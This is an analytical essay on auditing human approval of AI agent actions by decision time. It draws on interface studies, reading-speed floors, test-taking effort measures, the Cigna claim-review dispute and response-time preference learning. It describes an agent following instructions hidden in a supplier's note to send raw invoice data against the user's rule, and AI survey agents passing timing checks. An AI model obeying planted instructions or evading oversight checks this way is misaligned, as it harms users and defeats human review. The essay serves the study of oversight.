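How much a reviewer has to reconstruct depends on what the approval screen displays. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows their history. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and permits the tool, and the file name is ordinary. Only the file's origin shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

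The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half harmless and half violations, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Some violations were visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient, while others depended on earlier steps.

The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the effect of the pending action. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it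 to the auditor. It highlighted the two steps that supported this but did not label the request a violation.

| Interface | Median decision time | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| Exact details | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Log in time order | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
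| Ledger | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

Across the first three interfaces, people took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests as they received more information. The longer times probably reflect the work of reading and connecting the additional facts. That work was useful because the facts were available, whereas people who saw only the short description could not have discovered where the file came from, however long they thought.

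The ledger contained the same facts as the log, but people using it decided about 5 seconds sooner and approved fewer unsafe requests, 29 of 120 instead of 39. The most likely explanation is that the ledger left them less to reconstruct. In the drift-diffusion model, this corresponds to a higher drift rate.

The ledger may have made no difference to accuracy. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that it saved time is somewhat stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0. The ledger showed no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

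These results compare interfaces, so they do not show whether slow reviewers did better than fast ones using the same screen. The volunteers also saw a violation in every second request, which gave them more reason to stay alert than someone whose requests are nearly all harmless. Still, a company that replaced such a log with such a ledger could expect its median time-to-approve to fall by about 14%, and an auditor who treated longer decision times as a sign of care would report that oversight had got worse.

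Adding text can also slow people down without helping them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read extremely persuasive explanations of an AI's prediction took much longer to answer than the other groups, even though timing started only after the full explanation had appeared. Their decisions were no more accurate overall.

### A display that made errors quicker to find

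Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to speed up reconstruction for people checking an agent that looks things up on the web. The existing display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each to the relevant step, and marked whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half the answers were wrong.

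When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from judging correct answers.

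Participants' confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 out of 7 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one. The check marks may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside that requirement.

Participants spent about as long on the errors they missed as on the errors they caught, whichever display they used. With the old display, they averaged 252 seconds on missed errors and 271 on caught ones. With the new one, they averaged 234 and 230. A timer that turned red after five minutes may have narrowed the differences, and a dozen or so judgments in each group were too few to reveal a modest effect.

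### Confident reviewers of a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in favour of time as a sign of careful deliberation in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks, in which a coding agent wrote the code and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

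Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This association remained strong in a model that accounted for the round, the task's position and repeated observations of the same person. Participants' confidence differed little between the two outcomes. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

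Part of this five-minute difference resulted from catching the defect, so it is weaker evidence that time indicates scrutiny than it appears. The recorded time covered the whole task, and anyone who found the defect also had to correct the code and check it again. An approval log would include less of this repair time, since a reviewer who finds something wrong can click "deny" and leave the repair to the agent.

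Participants' actions were more revealing than their decision times. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required check, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look over its work. All of this would appear as review in an event log. But they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases. In one task, for example, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five of the 35 cases, participants did not see what the evidence meant.

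Thinking left few measurable traces. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43% where they did not. An auditor who discarded all time without typing as idling would remove a larger share of the successful reviews than of the failed ones. Based on these averages, successful reviews would fall from 10.8 minutes to roughly 4.1, and failed ones from 5.8 to about 3.3. A person who stops typing in a laboratory is probably reading or thinking, but an office worker may be away from her desk. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate the outcomes either.

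Asking reviewers how careful they were only partly helps. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their own thoroughness somewhat higher on the defects they caught (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.5), but the ratings were informative mainly for comparing one person's tasks, not for comparing people. General statements about one's habits seem to be less informative. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. Beforehand, 76% said they often checked an AI's output, but with only a standard warning at the start, participants noticed something questionable in 8.6% of cases.

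### Review time and errors in individual decisions

Most studies that relate individual decision times to errors concern AI advice, which a person can accept or reject much like an agent's request. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final choice. The final choices were right 75% of the time when they took less than 2 seconds and 67% when they took more than 20. Spillner and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not depend on time. They did not adjust these figures for case difficulty, so harder cases could account for the lower accuracy of the slow choices.

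A final choice made in 2 seconds could still be careful, because the participant had already studied the case before the clock restarted. People also took only about half as long when the AI agreed with them, but this speed led people to miss things. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, so they had little reason to read further.

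*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that slower answers were slightly less accurate among the initial answers people gave, before they could revise them in light of an AI's recommendation. Each additional 10 seconds was associated with a 2.2-point drop in accuracy, after controlling for the person and how noisy the image was. The average answer took 14 seconds. The result resembles the one from professional chess, and in both cases the controls may have missed some of the difficulty.

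In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed invented creatures from pictures, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Among people with little at stake whose first answer differed from the AI's, longer decisions went with keeping that answer, whether or not it was correct. An increase of one standard deviation in decision time went with roughly triple the odds of keeping a correct answer, but also with about 40% lower odds of accepting a needed correction.

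Another group stood to lose a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. They spent longer on the AI's advice than the low-stakes group did and accepted more of its mistakes. Johnson concludes that their longer deliberation was increasingly associated with accepting wrong advice. But the published odds ratios multiply to about 1 for this group, which supports only the weaker claim that decision time no longer predicted whether a person would resist a mistake.

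Professionals sometimes slow down when advice is wrong, but not by much. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), sleep technologists who classified recordings with the help of recommendations spent 0.3 seconds longer on wrong recommendations than on right ones for standard recordings, and 0.1 seconds longer for recordings that patients had set up themselves. Averaged over thousands of decisions, such a difference might show that technologists notice something, but it would be too small to detect in a single approval, where the recorded time also includes other things.

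Average decision time can mislead even when the software times every prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for everyday tasks through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group of 34 decided on every action. They spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per prompt, and approved 40% of the unrequested actions. For a second group of 44, an AI model automatically approved 8 of the necessary actions and left the other 10 for the participants to decide. They spent 120 seconds in total, or 12 seconds per prompt, and approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

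The second group blocked no more of the unrequested actions than the first, although it spent about 50% longer on each prompt, which would suggest more care. The automatic reviewer probably raised the average time by removing easier prompts, as saved rules do. Not every approval was a mistake. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

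## What very short decision times can rule out

A reviewer who approves a 120-word request after two seconds did not read it in those two seconds, however easy the case was. Reading takes a minimum amount of time, so a short enough time-to-approve rules it out. A long time-to-approve does not show that the reviewer read the request, because they could have spent the time on something else.

Bayes' rule shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose nobody can read the request in less than some minimum time, the floor. An approval below the floor then reduces the odds that the reviewer read the request to zero, whatever they were before. For an approval above the floor,

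odds of having read = odds beforehand × 1 / P(above the floor, given not read)

If 70% of unread approvals take longer than the floor because the reviewer was answering a message or had not noticed the request, a time above the floor raises the odds that the reviewer read the request by a factor of only 1.43.

### How long reading takes

To set a floor on decision times, an auditor needs to know how fast people read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, below the most often cited figure of 300. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. At the average rate, a 120-word request takes about 30 seconds to read.

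Thirty seconds is too high for a floor, though, because many people who read the whole request would finish sooner. The floor should be based on the fastest speed at which anyone could plausibly read. According to *Does reading speed matter?*, the fastest confirmed reading speed with comprehension is no more than 800 words a minute, and researchers obtained it by showing words one at a time in the same place, so that readers didn't have to move their eyes.

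| Rate | Words a minute | Time for 120 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual adult range | 175 | 41 s |
| Average | 238 | 30 s |
| Fast end of the usual adult range | 300 | 24 s |
| Skimming for ideas (an older estimate) | 450 | 16 s |
| Scanning for a particular word (an older estimate) | 650 | 11 s |
| Fastest confirmed in a laboratory | 800 | 9 s |

An approval after 20 seconds is suspicious but might come from an unusually fast reader. To finish the text in 5 seconds, a reviewer would have to read 1,440 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review of speed reading that concluded people cannot read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

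These rates are for prose, and many approval requests contain commands. A 60-character file path may count as one word but takes much longer to read than "the", so counting characters is fairer. Brysbaert quotes a rough estimate of 1,680 characters a minute, or 28 a second, including spaces, based on how many letters the eye takes in at each pause. At that rate, the path would take about two seconds. Unfamiliar code probably takes longer, so a minimum reading time based on prose will rarely flag someone who did read the request.

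### Rapid guessing in tests

Educational testers use very short response times to look for test takers who make no effort. Many tests have no consequences for the people who take them, and some of them click through without trying. Testers can ask them afterwards how hard they tried, but the answers depend on their honesty and do not show where in the test they gave up. A computer, by contrast, records the time taken on every question.

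The testing researchers Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong introduced a measure called response time effort in 2005. Each question i has a threshold Tᵢ. An answer that takes less time counts as a rapid guess, and any other answer counts as solution behaviour, an attempt to solve the problem. For a person who answers k questions,

response time effort = (number of answers with time ≥ Tᵢ) / k

Someone who spends at least the threshold time on 54 of 60 questions scores 0.90.

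Testers set thresholds in several ways. Wise and Kong based theirs on the length of the question and any accompanying text. Others plot the times for each question, which often form a narrow peak of very fast answers followed by a broad hump of slower ones, and put the threshold in the dip between them. A third method sets the threshold at a fixed share of the average time people spend on the question, such as 10%.

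Testers can check a threshold by measuring the accuracy of the answers below it. On a question with four options, people who answer without reading should be right about 25% of the time. Wise and Kong found that answers below their thresholds were right about as often as random guesses, while slower answers were right far more often. If a threshold is too high, the answers below it include some from people who know the answer, and accuracy rises above chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 34% of the answers below a threshold are right, and that people who try are right 70% of the time. If g is the share of guesses, 0.25g + 0.70(1 − g) = 0.34, so g = 0.8. One in five of the supposed guesses was a real attempt, so the tester should lower the threshold.

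*An Application of Item Response Time* (2006) later built the measure into scoring. In an ordinary scoring model, the probability of a right answer depends on the person's ability. The new model keeps that rule for solution behaviour but assumes that a rapid guess is right only at the rate of chance, so the guess carries no information about ability. *An investigation of examinee test-taking effort on a large-scale assessment* (Wise, Setzer and colleagues, 2013) extended the approach from locally developed tests to a large assessment.

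Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, addressed a limitation of the original measure, which works only for questions with fixed options that people must answer before moving on. An approval prompt with "allow" and "deny" buttons that makes the agent wait for an answer is almost exactly this kind of question, but a queue that reviewers can browse, leave and return to is not.

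Response time effort, applied to approvals, gives an upper limit on the share of requests a reviewer read in full. If 100 of her 500 approvals fall below the reading floor, she read at most 80% of the requests in full during the recorded decision times. She may have read far fewer, since a time above the floor doesn't show that she read the request.

The accuracy check is harder to apply to an approval log, because the log doesn't record which verdicts were correct. An equivalent check would test whether quick verdicts depend on the request at all. A reviewer who approves 97% of harmless requests and 97% of harmful ones in under two seconds is not responding to their content.

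### Respondents who answer too fast

Survey researchers call people who answer implausibly fast "speeders". They commonly flag or remove anyone who finishes in less than some fraction of the median time, such as a half or a third, or who spends too little time per word. If most people rush, the median falls, and so does any cutoff based on it. A cutoff based on reading speed avoids this problem. For the same reason, a company that compared each reviewer's times with her colleagues' would not detect a problem if everyone in the office clicked through without reading.

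Experimental economists face the same problem. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann warn that extremely quick responses, like very slow ones, often come from people who are not taking the experiment seriously. They add that how researchers handle such outliers can significantly change their conclusions, which is a reason to set a minimum response time before looking at the results.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over very short review times concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal company documents, that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PXDX flagged claims in which the diagnosis did not match Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for the test or treatment. Doctors then signed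 the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

At the average reading rate, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials would have taken 100 hours of doctors' time. Because the doctors signed in batches, the average does not show how long anyone looked at a particular claim, but spending longer on some claims would have left less time for the others.

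The number of denials supports a similar conclusion, even without recorded decision times. According to the same documents, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each claim, which is long enough to compare two codes but not to read a patient's file.

Cigna replied that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that the review takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company said the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and would not support the plaintiffs' case even if it were correct. It said that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information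 submitted with the claim, and could rely on policies that already reflected the medical literature. It did not list patients' full medical records among the materials reviewed. The two sides therefore disagree about both how long the reviews took and how much a doctor needed to read.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling settled only whether the case could go ahead.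 Its reasoning concerned who made the decision, so a director who waited a minute before pushing the button would have the same problem.

Two named plaintiffs remain. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties agreed that, if the judge approves, the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients. Written arguments on that request would end in March 2027. An earlier order sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

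### When a quick approval can be a careful one

If a decision time is shorter than the minimum needed to read the full text, the reviewer did not read all of it during the logged interval. Scrutiny is still possible, because the reviewer may not have needed to read the full text then. An auditor can test most explanations for why the reviewer didn't need to.

She may have read the material before the request appeared, for example by following the agent's work, but only if the text already existed. If the agent wrote the command three seconds before she approved it, she had at most three seconds to read it. Her explanation is plausible if the command was part of a plan she had open for ten minutes and the command did not change afterwards.

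Another reviewer may say that he recognised the request. The log should then contain an earlier request with the same text, and at least one occasion on which he spent long enough to read it. Near matches are suspect, because someone who recognises a command by its first few words will approve it just as quickly when it deletes a different folder. Even an exact match can mislead. Zhong and colleagues describe an ordinary build command that does harm only because of what the project contains. A quick decision can also mean that the reviewer saw that the case was very hard and gave up.

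A reviewer can sometimes refuse a request after reading only one field. If company policy forbids sending files to outside addresses, reading the recipient is enough, and that takes a second or two. The minimum plausible decision time should then depend on the length of that field. This applies more to refusals than to approvals, because one acceptable field seldom shows that the rest of the request is harmless. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the recipient was on the approved list, but the request was dangerous because of where the file came from.

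Finally, the reviewer may have relied on a check that someone or something else had already done. Cigna makes this defence, which can be a good one. An engineer who approves a change in two seconds because 4,000 automatic tests passed may have better grounds than a colleague who read it for ten minutes. But the scrutiny then comes from the tests, so how far the approval can be trusted depends on how well they cover what could go wrong.

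In one claim that ProPublica followed, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test as medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the patient's records and found that the test had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The software had established only that the diagnosis code was not on the list, not whether this patient needed the test. We can't tell from a single case how often that happened, or from appeals, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

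### Why most careless approvals pass

A floor identifies only the most extreme haste. If the floor is 9 seconds for 120 words, a reviewer who spends 10 seconds passes, although an average reader could read only a third of the text in that time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed a hidden defect spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task, and no floor based on reading speed would have flagged them.

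The usefulness of a minimum reading time also depends on the length of the request. At 800 words a minute, a 12-word command takes 0.9 seconds to read, and few people could notice a prompt and click on it much faster than that. This floor is therefore almost useless for the short commands that coding agents often ask about. For a change of 2,000 lines with ten words each, the floor would be 25 minutes, and an average reader would need 84. Nearly every approval of such a change will fall below the floor, including those by reviewers who sensibly went straight to the risky parts.

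Reviewers who know about a 30-second floor can also read their email until it passes and then click "approve". If everyone who approves without reading does this, the share of unread approvals above the floor rises from 70% to 100%, the factor in the formula at the start of this section falls from 1.43 to 1, and passing the floor is no longer evidence of reading. Disabling the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds also puts every approval above the floor, whether or not the pause makes anyone think.

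People adapt to whatever their managers time. At Cigna, the pressure was to decide quickly. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly*, report that the company tracked every minute its doctors spent on decisions. Debby Day, a former medical director, said her bosses told her to work faster while she was catching errors in the files. In one file, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial.

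Software can wait as easily as people can. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each complete the same survey 40 times and compared them with 3,242 people. The agents' written answers distinguished them from people much more clearly than their timing and clicks did. One agent took a median of 453 seconds over the whole survey, longer than the five minutes implied by the human participants' pay, so a minimum total time would have missed it. But it spent only about a tenth of a second in each of the first four text boxes, which a minimum time per box would have caught.

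A floor on approval times works better when it applies to batches as well as to single requests. Suppose a reviewer opens 25 requests of 120 words each, waits three minutes and approves them all. Each approval has a logged time of three minutes, six times what an average reader needs. But together the requests contain 3,000 words, so she would have had to read 1,000 words a minute. To pass the batch check without reading, she would have to open the requests one at a time and wait 30 seconds on each, which would take as long as reading them.

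## Adjusting approval times for the case and the reviewer

An approval that takes 20 seconds meets a 9-second minimum, but it may still be hasty if similar requests usually take 40. An auditor therefore has to compare the approval time with the normal time for that kind of case. Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences have worked on a similar correction, but they treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, while an auditor may treat a fast approval as a sign of neglect.

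### Fast choices as strong preferences

Companies train chatbots partly by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer rises with the difference between its score and the other answer's. The drift-diffusion model gives the same formula for choices if the drift rate is proportional to that difference, and it also predicts how long each choice takes.

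A choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip most of the products it recommends. Suppose a customer's caution is 1 and her drift rate towards skipping is 4 for one product and 8 for another. She skips both almost every time, so the shop can't tell from her choices which one she likes less. But she takes 0.25 units of time on average to skip the first and 0.125 to skip the second.

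Li and colleagues estimate the strength of a preference by dividing the average choice, counted as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, by the average decision time. With s = 1, the formulas from the earlier section give

mean choice / mean decision time = tanh(vb) / [(b/v) · tanh(vb)] = v/b

In simulations built from three sets of real choices and response times, this estimate identified people's favourite options more reliably than choices alone. The response times helped mainly when preferences were strong, because when preferences were weak, choices already varied enough to be informative.

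The estimate measures v/b, the drift rate divided by caution, so it can't distinguish strong evidence from low caution. A reviewer with a drift rate of 4 and a caution of 1 scores 4, and so does a reviewer with a drift rate of 2 and a caution of 0.5. But on these cases the first reviewer is right 99.97% of the time and the second 88%.

A fast answer can reasonably be interpreted in two ways, depending on what stays constant. If caution stays the same, a faster choice suggests a higher drift rate, which preference researchers want to measure. A faster approval suggests lower caution, which worries auditors, if difficulty stays the same, but both caution and difficulty vary in an approval log.

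*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on constant caution. Its method is meant to find the average preference of a group of anonymous people who disagree. Suppose two people prefer answer A with a drift rate of 1, and a third prefers answer B with a drift rate of 3. If all three have a caution of 1, A wins 59% of the group's choices, although the average preference favours B. The third person's choices take less than half as long as the others', and the method uses such time differences to recover the average preference, even if each person makes only one choice.

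Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the direction of the group's average preference, the method scored about 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement is small because choices alone already did well on these data. They acknowledge that caution may in practice vary between people and over time. If applied to approvals, their method would treat someone who clicks "approve" without reading as having an exceptionally strong preference for approving.

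### Comparing a time with its expected value

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, come closer to what an auditor needs, because they estimate an expected time for each question and use the difference between the actual and expected times. With caution set to 1, their estimate of a preference amounts to

average of [choice − (actual time − expected time) × first guess] / expected time

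The first guess is a rough estimate of the preference, usually based on choices alone. If a person takes longer than expected to choose the option that the first guess favours, the formula gives that choice less weight.

The formula is useful because errors in the expected time largely cancel out. Suppose the true drift rate is 0.5, so the mean decision time is 0.92 and the mean choice is 0.46. A researcher who divides the mean choice by an expected time that is 10% too high gets 0.45, which is 9% too low. With a first guess that is 10% too low, the formula gives 0.495, which is only 1% too low.

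Sawarni and colleagues prove that small errors in the expected time have no first-order effect on their estimates. In their experiments, their method does better than using choices alone or simple division. But they simulated the response times, even in the experiment on preferences between images, so the results show how well the method works when people behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

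This protection comes from averaging over many choices, so an auditor judging a single approval can't count on it. If a request usually takes 40 seconds and the auditor believes it takes 25, an approval after 20 seconds will appear to have taken 80% of the usual time instead of 50%.

### How ResponseRank compares like with like

ResponseRank is a method that avoids estimating expected times. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a suitable group, such as one annotator's choices. (Annotators are the people who compare the answers.) The method has five steps:

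1. Sort the comparisons into groups in which the times should mean the same thing, for example by annotator, or by annotator and length of text.
2. Rewrite each comparison as a preferred answer and a rejected one.
3. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, and add a dummy entry with a score of 0 at the end.
4. Have the reward model score every answer, and subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's. The difference is the predicted strength of the preference.
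5. Train the reward model so that the predicted strengths reproduce the ranking in each group.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time. The chance that an entry with strength s takes the next place is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all entries not yet ranked. Suppose an annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the reward model predicts strengths of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. Including the dummy entry, the fastest choice has a 50% chance of taking first place, and training raises this probability. The dummy entry ensures that training also favours positive strengths, so the reward model learns both which answer the annotator preferred and how strongly. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the standard one.

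Only the order of the times matters. If an annotator answers the phone in the middle of a comparison, that comparison drops to the bottom of the ranking, but a ten-minute call distorts the ranking no more than a one-minute call.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices. They divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the times in each group by a different random number, as if some annotators were much slower than others. ResponseRank matched the standard method, which does not use times, with 61–83% of the data.

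Grouping the times was essential. When a drift-diffusion model generated the choices, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for the standard method, which ignores decision times. A version that ranked all the times together, without grouping, predicted only 69.9%, so using uncorrected times was worse than ignoring them. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave every group the same speed, ranking all the times together worked about as well as grouping them.

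The method failed on real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons by 227 annotators and tested the models on a separate benchmark. The model trained with response times scored 47.2, compared with 52.6 for the standard method and 47.7 for a version that ranked the comparisons at random. A version that ranked them by annotator agreement scored 55.6, so the ranking method can work when it has a good measure of strength.

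The recorded times seem to have been a poor measure because they also covered other work, such as rating the strength of the preference and giving reasons for it. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators. Also adjusting for length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Kaufmann and colleagues also suggest that some consistently fast annotators may have done poor work. ResponseRank would wrongly treat their quick answers as strong preferences if it compared them with everyone else's.

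An auditor could apply this grouping by comparing each approval only with the same reviewer's approvals of similar requests. This would prevent a naturally slow reader from looking careful, but it would hide a reviewer who is careless about everything, because her approvals would look normal next to each other. Narrow groups also leave few approvals to compare. In the annotators' data, grouping by annotator left 2% of comparisons alone in their group, and adding 32 length categories raised this to 42%.

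### The log-time model

Educational testers have a model that keeps the case and the person apart without discarding either. Van der Linden (2006), in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, gave each person a speed and each question a time intensity, which reflects how long the question tends to take. For approvals, the model becomes

log time = expected log time for the case + reviewer's usual slowness + remainder

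Response times bunch together at the low end and have a long tail of slow ones, and taking logarithms makes their distribution roughly symmetric. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences. A slow reviewer is more likely to take 50% longer on every case than exactly 10 seconds longer, and on the log scale a 50% increase is always the same amount.

Take two approvals, one of a complicated request and one of a simple request:

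| | Complicated request | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Logged time | 20 s | 9 s |
| Usual time for such a case | 40 s | 6 s |
| Logged time divided by usual time | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference in logs | −0.69 | +0.41 |

The raw times suggest that the complicated request received more than twice as much attention as the simple one. Comparing each time with the usual time for that kind of case reverses the ranking, because the complicated request received half the normal time and the simple request received one and a half times the normal time. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) uses the same kind of comparison for test questions, with a score of zero for a person who takes about the median time.

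Correcting for the reviewer can change the result again. Suppose the reviewer of the complicated request usually takes half as long as other people, and the reviewer of the simple request usually takes one and a half times as long. Both remainders are then zero, because each reviewer behaved as usual. The auditor still should not conclude that both approvals are fine, because the reviewer who usually takes half as long may be an expert or may skim everything. Skimming would show up in her usual pace but not in the remainder, so an auditor has to look at both.

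To decide whether half the usual time is unusual, the auditor also needs to know how much times vary. If the remainders follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8% of approvals, or 40 in a log of 500, will take half the expected time or less even if nothing is wrong. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the share rises to 19%. The spread can differ from case to case, and van der Linden's model allows for this.

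A reviewer's usual speed may also change. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) gives each person a change point, after which their response times shift. Suppose a reviewer takes the expected time on her first 30 requests of the day and half the expected time on the next 20. The geometric mean of her times is 76% of the expected time. If the auditor treats this average as her normal speed, her last 20 approvals appear to take 66% of her normal time, when the figure relative to her first 30 is 50%. A model with a change point would separate the two periods but would not explain the change, which might result from fatigue or from a run of requests that she had learned to recognise.

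### Where expected times come from

On a test, many people answer each question, so testers can estimate how long it usually takes. Van der Linden tried his model on an adaptive test for the US armed services. Adaptive tests give different people different questions, but many people still answer each one. An approval request usually goes to one reviewer, once, so an auditor can't tell from one long decision time whether the case was demanding or the reviewer was slow.

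An auditor therefore has to group requests by type or predict the usual time from their features. The simplest feature is length. Educational researchers have used it in this way: *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* (2018) mentions a 2005 model by Beck that combined response time with question length to detect disengaged students. A prediction for approvals might be

expected log time = a + c · log(words) + d · log(steps)

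where "steps" is the number of earlier actions by the agent that the reviewer has to understand. If c is 0.5, a request four times as long takes twice as long to review. The auditor can add terms for the type of tool and the design of the approval screen. Without a term for the screen, a switch to a clearer display, such as Hossain and colleagues' ledger, would make reviewers look hastier.

The adjustment also requires several reviewers to handle the same types of request. If one person reviews all the database changes and nothing else, no calculation can show whether database changes take longer to review or she is a slower reviewer.

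Length is only a partial guide to difficulty. A list of 200 temporary files to delete takes longer to read than a one-line change to a rule about who can see customer records, but the rule change may be harder to judge. If the auditor predicts times from length alone, a reviewer who struggles with the rule change will seem unusually careful. In the annotators' data, the correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the variation, which suggests how much length can leave out.

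A more serious problem is that these predictions come from the reviewers' own behaviour. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Random Guessing Behaviors* defines time intensity as the average time the population needs for a question. But a log records only the time people took, which may be less than they needed. If everyone skims, the predicted time will be the time it takes to skim.

Suppose reading a certain type of request takes 45 seconds and skimming it takes 5. If half of the reviewers skim, the average time, calculated on the log scale, is 15 seconds. A skimmer takes a third of this time and a reader takes three times as long, so the difference is easy to see. If 90% skim, the average falls to 6.2 seconds. A skimmer now takes 80% of the average time and looks normal, while a reader takes seven times as long and seems to have left her desk.

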